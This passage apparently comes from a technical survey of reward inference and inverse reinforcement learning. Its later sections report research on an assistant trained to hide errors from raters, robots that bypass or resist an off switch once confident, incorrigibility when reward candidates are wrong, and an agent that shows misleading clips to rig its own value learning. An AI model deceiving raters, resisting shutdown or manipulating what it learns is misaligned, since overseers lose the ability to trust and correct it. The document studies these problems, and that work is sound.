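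$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,v(s')+v(s)$$

The agent can observe π, but π does not restrict v. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 degrees of freedom remain undetermined. Cao and colleagues say this happens because an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the states it leads to.

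Changing the discount factor separates the two parts. Suppose the person at the buttons has λ = 3. If she gets 1 for each step in the room, pressing a is worth 9 at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 1 at 0.5, so the probability that she presses a falls from 0.95 to 0.58. If she gets 9 for the press itself, the probability stays at 0.95. It also stays at 0.95 under the shaped reward of 9 for entering the room, because shaping preserves behaviour only for the discount factor in its formula. Rewiring the buttons instead would separate the reward for pressing a from the two rewards that depend on the room.

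Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors or two sets of dynamics identify the reward up to a constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of reward shaping. The condition fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second could turn the reward into the same new function. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts and also covers two experts who share an environment but discount differently.

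Two environments that satisfy the condition may still be too similar to be useful. If the person's discount factor changed only from 0.9 to 0.89, the probability of pressing a would fall from 0.953 to 0.937. The agent would need well over a thousand presses in each setting to detect this change reliably. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that when the equations linking the two policies are close to degenerate, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward.

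A deadline can help identify the reward just as a second discount factor can, because the person cares mostly about immediate rewards near the end of a task but also considers later ones before then. Cao and colleagues show that one environment is enough if the reward doesn't change over time, the agent knows the reward for the final state, and the person's actions can lead to varied enough sequences of states.

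### Choosing the tasks

If different environments are so informative, the agent can choose them as it would choose questions. Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about the reward. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, doesn't change behaviour in any environment. They call the resulting ambiguity representational unidentifiability, and compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. Experimental unidentifiability is ambiguity that the agent can remove by observing behaviour in other environments.

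They first let the experimenter set the transition probabilities at will, with a reward that depends only on the state:

1. Pair up the states and let the person either stay where she is or move to the partner state. Keep the state she prefers from each pair and repeat until only the best remains. Find the worst in the same way.
2. In every other state, offer her a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise.
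3. Adjust α separately for each state, halving the range each time, until the agent knows where she is indifferent.

Step 2 is the standard gamble from decision analysis, except that the person answers by acting. One experiment tests all states at once, so with d states the method reaches accuracy ε in O(log(d/ε)) experiments. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, that is about 20 experiments. But each experiment has to reveal the person's complete policy, and nobody can change the real world as freely as the method requires.

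Amin and Singh therefore also study an experimenter with a limited set of environments. At each step, this experimenter greedily picks the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most reward functions, however uninformative the person's behaviour is. To come within ε of what the best strategy can guarantee with n experiments, it needs about n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the volume of the initial set of reward functions. They tested the idea in 10 × 10 mazes whose walls the experimenter could move. One square was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the experimenter watched the agent in only one maze, its estimate for at least one square was off by more than 5, even with the best of many combinations of maze and settings.

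Usually the agent can't choose its tasks, and has to work on whatever comes up. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person whose own reward θ\* stays the same while the tasks change. In driving, θ\* might cover courtesy to pedestrians, and the task might be to park. Each round goes as follows:

1. The agent sees the environment and a known task reward R.
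2. It proposes a policy for the total reward θ\* + R.
3. If the policy falls short of the best by no more than ε, the person accepts it.
4. Otherwise she counts a mistake and demonstrates the best policy.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible values for θ\* and plans as if the centre were correct. After a mistake, the demonstration shows on which side of the centre θ\* lies, so the agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid round what is left. With d unknown reward parameters, it makes at most

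$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes, however awkward the sequence of tasks. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that on some sequences any algorithm must make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε), so a better algorithm might remove one factor of d but not both. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead of complete policies, their bound grows roughly with d²/ε². An agent that can choose the tasks needs only O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, because it can add known task rewards to find the point at which the person changes her mind about each state.

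The mistake bound doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn θ\*. If every task is the same, the agent copies the first demonstration and never needs to know more, which is consistent with the reply from decision theory. When a new task makes a hidden difference matter, the agent may err and then learn from the correction. The robot at the buttons would press button a once after the rewiring, and the person would then show it button b. But the bound limits the number of mistakes, not their severity, so a disaster counts the same as a wrong button. It also assumes that the person checks every proposal and demonstrates the best policy without error.

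### When the person's way of planning is unknown too

All these results assume that the agent knows how the person turns her reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The agent sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects them, if only one that ignores the reward and always returns π. Three pairs fit the person at the buttons:

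| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action | Likes the room |
| Picks the worst action | Dislikes the room |
| Follows a habit of pressing whichever button opens the door | Cares about nothing |

More environments don't help, because all three predict that she will press b after the rewiring. An agent that tries to serve her could therefore do badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

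Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program for any pair that fits her behaviour, including the true one, needs only a few extra lines to compute her policy and then output a planner that always returns it, together with a reward of zero. This empty explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest one that fits. Similarly, putting a minus sign in front of the reward and having the planner reverse it adds very little to the program, so preferring simpler explanations doesn't reliably distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite. Counting running time as well as length makes little difference.

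They also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the empty one, because it has to record exactly how and when people are biased. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, but present the claim as a conjecture. It could be wrong, because the shortest program that predicts a person's behaviour might work by computing what she wants and how she plans. The true pair would then be only slightly longer than that program. Physicists face a similar problem when they divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions, and preferring simpler answers seems to work well there. But the shortest program might instead predict her behaviour without anything that resembles a planner or a reward.

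Even if the conjecture fails, the opposite reward remains almost as simple as the true one. A simplicity prior halves a reward's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make the opposite reward about 1,000 times less likely. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds only up to a constant, so a designer could hardly rely on the prior to rule out the opposite reward.

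The agent instead needs an assumption about people that it can't get from watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and note that people must share some, since they often agree about what others want. The Boltzmann and Bradley-Terry models are strong normative assumptions. Even the weaker assumption that a person picks the better of two options more often than the worse rules out the planner that always picks the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to a method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's systematic mistakes.

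Asking her still requires an assumption, because an answer is also an action. If she says she likes the room, the agent can conclude that she does only if it assumes she tends to tell the truth.

The agent could also look at how a person reached a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She calls. She may want his money and think her hand is probably better, or she may want him to win and take his betting as a sign that he will. If the agent could read her decision procedure, it would see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. To do this with a human brain, it would first have to work out which activity represents "I expect to win".

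## Checking the model of the person who answers

An agent uses its response model both to estimate a question's value before asking it and to interpret the answer. If the model is wrong, the agent may expect to gain from a question that makes its decision worse, and it cannot detect this from its calculation.

Suppose the robot in the yard shows the owner clips of plans A and B and assumes that she picks the better plan 90% of the time. It expects a reward of 2.4 if it asks and 0.5 if it goes round the bed at once. But the clips show how fast each plan is and leave out the flower bed, so she picks A 90% of the time whatever she wants, and her answer contains no information about the reward. The robot crosses the bed if she says A, which is worth −0.5 on average, and goes round if she says B, which is worth 0.5. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4 on average, which is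 0.9 less than going round at once. If the robot asks again and hears A a second time, its probability for r₁ rises from 0.75 to 0.96, although the second answer is as uninformative as the first.

Other errors do much less damage. If an owner with r₁ picks A with probability a, and an owner with any other candidate picks A with probability b, the robot gets 2.5a + 0.5 − 3.5b on average. Asking therefore helps whenever a is more than 1.4 times b. If the owner picks the better plan only 70% of the time, the robot still gets 1.2 on average. The robot can badly misjudge how often she errs and still gain from asking, provided her errors aren't too biased towards A.

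### How much error the inference tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which errors in modeling the person an agent can tolerate when it has unlimited demonstrations. An agent that assumes the Boltzmann model still finds the best policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If only the rationality parameter is wrong, the agent also ranks all policies correctly, although the parameter still matters when the agent has seen only a few actions. An agent that assumes the person always acts optimally can't tolerate such errors. The Boltzmann result doesn't cover the owner who judges the clips by speed, because under r₂, r₃ and r₄ she most often picks the worse plan.

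None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that there is no such guarantee.

For example, the person in the corridor gets 1 for each step in the room. Suppose her discount factor is 0.89, so that pressing button a is worth 8.1 to her, but the robot assumes 0.9. One reward function that fits her behaviour under that assumption gives −900 for entering the room and 100.9 for each step inside, since −900 + 9 × 100.9 is also 8.1. If the robot later learns her real discount factor and plans with it, entering the room is worth about −84 under this function, and the robot keeps her out. A prior concentrated on rewards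 of around 1 would give such a function almost no weight. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions may avoid the problem, but the true function has to remain in the set.

They also prove that, for any continuous response model, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can lead to a very different reward function. The practical harm may be small. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 who prefers A to B by 0.001 picks A 50.025% of the time, and one with the opposite preference picks it 49.975%. A robot that confuses the two gets her preference backwards, but she loses only 0.001. This is a complete failure under the theorem's distance measure because it rescales all reward functions to the same length.

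Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too begin with a negative result. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes but whose reward parameters are far from those the robot infers. In their example, the robot sees someone choose one number between 0 and 1. She follows the assumed model unless her reward parameter is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in an extremely narrow band around the one the robot saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because her bias would have to affect exactly the actions in the data.

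Their positive result limits the average error in the inferred parameters θ̃:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ\* is the true parameter vector, π\* is the person's actual policy and π̃ is the robot's model of it. The constant c measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the reward parameters change. The left side is a squared error, so reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the bound on the unsquared error.

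Hong and colleagues apply this bound to a slightly wrong discount factor and get a finite error, whereas Skalse and Abate find no guarantee. The results differ because of c. If shaping can change the reward function without changing behaviour, the likelihood is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, but Skalse and Abate object that this is rarely true. A better model of the person should therefore help when the designer has reduced the reward to a few parameters that the data can identify. Neither paper offers assurance that it will help if the reward can be almost any function.

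Hong and colleagues also used data from ten people who played a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate them, then moved the robot's assumed model of the player step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitator. The robot's error in inferring the pad's position shrank steadily. But the robot had to infer only one number, and the imitator was used in place of the people.

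*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares a robot that has the correct model of a simulated person's bias with one that always assumes the Boltzmann model. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than differences between biases did. In one gridworld, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further off. The Boltzmann robot concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same problem with real players in Minecraft.

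### Options she never considered

A response model also makes an assumption about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she didn't notice the cheaper ones. If a robot assumes she saw both, it concludes that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

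The same mistake can stop the robot in the yard from asking a useful question. When it saw the owner follow plan B, it assumed she had chosen among all four plans, and its probability for r₁ fell to 0.007. If she never thought of crossing the bed, she chose among only B, C and D, and the probability of r₁ should have stayed at 0.25. The robot goes round the bed in either case. But it values learning the true reward function at 0.91 instead of the correct 3.1, so it won't ask if asking reduces the reward by 1.

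Freedman and colleagues simulated people in four gridworlds and varied how the robot's assumed options differed from the real ones. They measured regret against a robot that knew the real options, so a negative number means that the mistake helped:

| Options the robot assumes | Person had the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and more | Yes | −0.04 |
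| Some real, some not | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and more | No | 0.228 |
| Some real, some not | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the high mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. These cases can happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. In one case, she had only two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot compared it with shorter, safer routes she didn't have, and inferred that she preferred lava and longer routes. Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set, because her choice can't be the worst in a set that contains everything she considered, as long as she had more than one option.

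### Raters who see only part of what happened

The person may know her options but not see what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the person rating it sees only a log.

For example, suppose a failed installation is worth −4 if the error is visible and −5 if it is hidden, since a hidden error is harder to repair. A log without a message could also mean that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. If the rater thinks a silent log hides a failure with probability h, she values it at −5h, so she prefers it to a visible error whenever h is below 0.8. A reward model that treats her ratings as accurate will therefore train the assistant to hide errors, even if she is moderately suspicious of silent logs.

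Lang and colleagues prove that if the true state fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best to her without being best has at least one of two faults. They define both by comparison with a truly optimal policy that looks worse:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy looks better, and the rater overestimates it by more.
- **Overjustification.** The rater underestimates the policy by less, but it achieves less.

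Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work she did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The theorem also applies to direct preference optimisation.

They examine including the rater's limited view in the response model, so that the learner treats each rating as a judgment of what the rater believes happened. With unlimited comparisons, the learner can determine the return of every trajectory up to a constant, except for differences that cancel out in the rater's beliefs. For example, if a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, the learner can infer only an average of the two returns from her ratings, and some reward functions that fit those ratings still favour hiding errors.

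In four small simulated cases, the ordinary method never found the best policy. The method given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck because the ratings fit more than one answer. They also prove that when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. In practice, a designer would have to find out what each rater believes about things the rater can't see.

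### Noticing that something is wrong

An agent doesn't have to fix the person's error rate in advance. It can learn her reliability along with her reward, and treat low reliability as a sign that its candidates are wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply this to a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a table. The robot keeps a joint belief over the reward weights θ and the rationality parameter β:

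$$b'(\theta,\beta)\propto P(\text{input}\mid\theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

Doubling all the weights has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so the length of θ is fixed. β then measures how well each set of weights explains what the person did.

The robot considered three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup close to the table, the robot found the right weights with a high β. A real person's noisier demonstration led to the same weights with a lower β. When the demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, a distance that wasn't one of the features, the robot's belief spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β. The robot can then stop and ask what the person means, or ignore the input. Ignoring it happens automatically as β approaches zero, because every set of weights then makes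 the input equally likely.

This method would not help the robot in the yard, because it can detect inconsistent answers and the owner's answers are consistently biased. Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that she is right 90% of the time and that she answers at random. It asks "A or B?" ten times and hears A nine times, which is what it would expect from an owner with r₁ who is right 90% of the time. The robot becomes 91% sure that she is reliable, gives r₁ a probability of 0.93 and crosses the bed.

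The robot could test for this problem with a control question that shows her two clips of the same plan, one faster than the other. None of its four candidates gives her a reason to prefer either clip, so she should pick the faster one about half the time. If she picks it at least nine times out of ten, that is strong evidence that speed affects her answers, because it would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. However, the designer has to suspect that speed matters before including such a question.

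Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing feature for ordinary noise, especially if its set of possible objectives is large enough to explain almost any input. They say the robot then needs much more input, until no single objective can explain all of it. How to choose questions that produce suitably varied input remains an open problem. The questions with the highest EVOI may not produce it, because the EVOI calculation assumes that the candidate objectives include the right one and that the response model is correct.

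### Whether the agent lets itself be stopped

If the designer can't be sure the response model is right, she will want to be able to stop the agent. An agent that is uncertain about the reward has some reason to let her. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) represents this as a game in which the robot moves first. It can carry out an action whose value U it isn't sure of, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. If she always decides correctly, letting her decide adds

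$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This is the EVOI of her decision, so it is never negative. It falls to zero once the robot is sure whether U is positive.

Suppose the robot in the yard wants to cross the bed, which is worth 10 under r₁ and −4 otherwise, and the owner can switch it off:

| Probability of r₁ | Cross at once | She decides, no errors | She decides, wrong 10% of the time |
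|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5.80 | 7.00 | 6.18 |
| 0.90 | 8.60 | 9.00 | 8.06 |
| 0.99 | 9.86 | 9.90 | 8.91 |

If she never makes mistakes, the robot always gains by waiting for her decision, though it gains only 0.04 when the probability of r₁ is 0.99. If she is wrong 10% of the time, the robot expects to do better by bypassing her once that probability passes 0.78. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

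A wrong response model can also remove the safeguard of waiting for the owner's permission. After two misleading answers, the robot gives r₁ a probability of 0.96 and stops waiting, although r₁ is no more likely than before.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's mistake in the reward candidates can have the same effect. If the programmer leaves out r₂, r₃ and r₄, crossing the bed is good under every remaining candidate. The robot then treats an order to stop as the owner's mistake, because the order makes sense under none of its candidates. Carey argues for systems that obey a shutdown command even when the prior is wrong, and that rely on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly. He also discusses difficulties with simple ways of building them.

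A robot that always obeys will also follow the person's mistaken orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) compares a robot that obeys every order with robots that use the orders to estimate what the person wants. With a perfect model, a robot that estimates can always do better. If its model lacks features the person cares about, it obeys less often than it should. If the model has extra, irrelevant features, it obeys more often and still achieves more than the robot that always obeys. The paper therefore recommends giving the robot the more complex model.

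That advice conflicts with the method of Bobu and colleagues, because a robot with many features can explain almost any order and will seldom notice that a feature is missing. *Should Robots be Obedient?* proposes another test. A robot that follows the reward parameters most consistent with a person's orders should nearly always obey the first order, because some setting of the parameters will usually explain a single order. If the robot would refuse that order, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should defer more to the person.

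### When the agent has nothing left to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, argues that reward uncertainty can't provide lasting control. *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI system whose designers tell it to accept shutdown because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. The system may do better to learn what they know by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer.

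Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as a reply to CHAI, Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. It gives the example of an AI that will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. The AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but it can't learn from their answers that they don't want the paperclips.

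*The Off-Switch Game*, which Russell co-wrote, suggests a reply. A robot stops deferring when it is certain whether the person would approve its action. If it is right, she loses nothing, because it does what she would have allowed anyway. The designer should give it a broad prior to keep it from becoming certain too soon.

This reply works if the robot's final belief is correct. If the response model is good and the candidates include the true reward function, more evidence should lead the robot to that function or to one that the data can't distinguish from it. With a bad response model, more evidence can make the robot certain of a false reward function, and it will then resist correction when the person most needs to correct it. A broad prior doesn't prevent this. The robot in the yard started with the true candidate on its list and still concluded from the owner's answers that her reward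 function was r₁. MIRI's objection is therefore strongest against a designer who relies on uncertainty alone to keep the agent under control.

Even a person who never errs may be unable to correct the agent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe an "inference ceiling", which arises when every action that is optimal for her real goal is also optimal for another goal. If k actions are optimal for the real goal and m for the other, seeing her take one of the k actions multiplies the odds of the real goal by at most m/k. With k = 1 and m = 2, an agent that starts by giving the real goal a probability of 0.01 reaches only about 0.02, however carefully she chooses. It will carry on as before unless it assumes that she chose the action to teach it.

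### Gaining by steering the answers

An agent that acts while it learns can also influence what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) says that when an agent updates its values, it is selecting the values it will later have. If some values are easier to satisfy than others, the agent may have a reason to steer towards the easier ones.

The robot in the yard can show the owner either a clear clip, which includes the flower bed, or a misleading one, which shows only speed. With the clear clip, she picks the better plan 90% of the time. The robot interprets her answer to either clip as if the clip were clear, but it has learned from experience that people say A 90% of the time after seeing the misleading one. After hearing A, it values plan A at 6.5, and after hearing B, it values the best plan at 0.64. By its own estimate, the misleading clip is worth 0.9 × 6.5 + 0.1 ×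 0.64 = 5.9 and the clear one 2.4. It therefore shows her the misleading clip, whose actual value is −0.4.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines two conditions that rule out such gains. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. The robot's process fails this test, because it expects to end up with an average probability for r₁ of 0.68 after the misleading clip and 0.25 after the clear one. An agent passes if it predicts answers with the same response model it uses to interpret them. For any question q,

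$$\sum_o P(o\mid q)\,P(r\mid o,q)=\sum_o P(o\mid r,q)\,\psi(r)=\psi(r).$$

The possible new beliefs then average out to the old one whichever clip the robot shows, so it can't expect to push its belief towards r₁.

This condition isn't enough by itself. Suppose the robot could roll a four-sided die and adopt whichever reward candidate came up. Each candidate would keep an average probability of 1/4, so the process would be unriggable. But the robot would then treat that candidate as the true reward function and expect 4.0 from following the matching plan. It would prefer the die to the clear clip, although a plan chosen at random is worth only 0.25.

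The second condition, that the process be *uninfluenceable*, excludes the die. The agent must treat the reward function as a fact about the world that its actions can reveal but not alter. A die roll reveals nothing about the owner, so it should not change the robot's belief. If the robot also knows how the misleading clip affects her, it learns nothing from her answer and has no reason to show her that clip.

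An uninfluenceable process can still reach the wrong conclusion. If the robot wrongly believes that both clips are clear, and uses that belief to predict and interpret her answers, it has no incentive to mislead her but may do so by accident.

The training that Lang and colleagues analyse doesn't meet the first condition. The assistant learns by trial and error which logs earn high ratings, while the reward model treats every rating as if the person had seen everything. Building what she could see into the reward model would remove part of that mismatch, but the assistant could still learn to hide its errors where her ratings leave the reward ambiguous.
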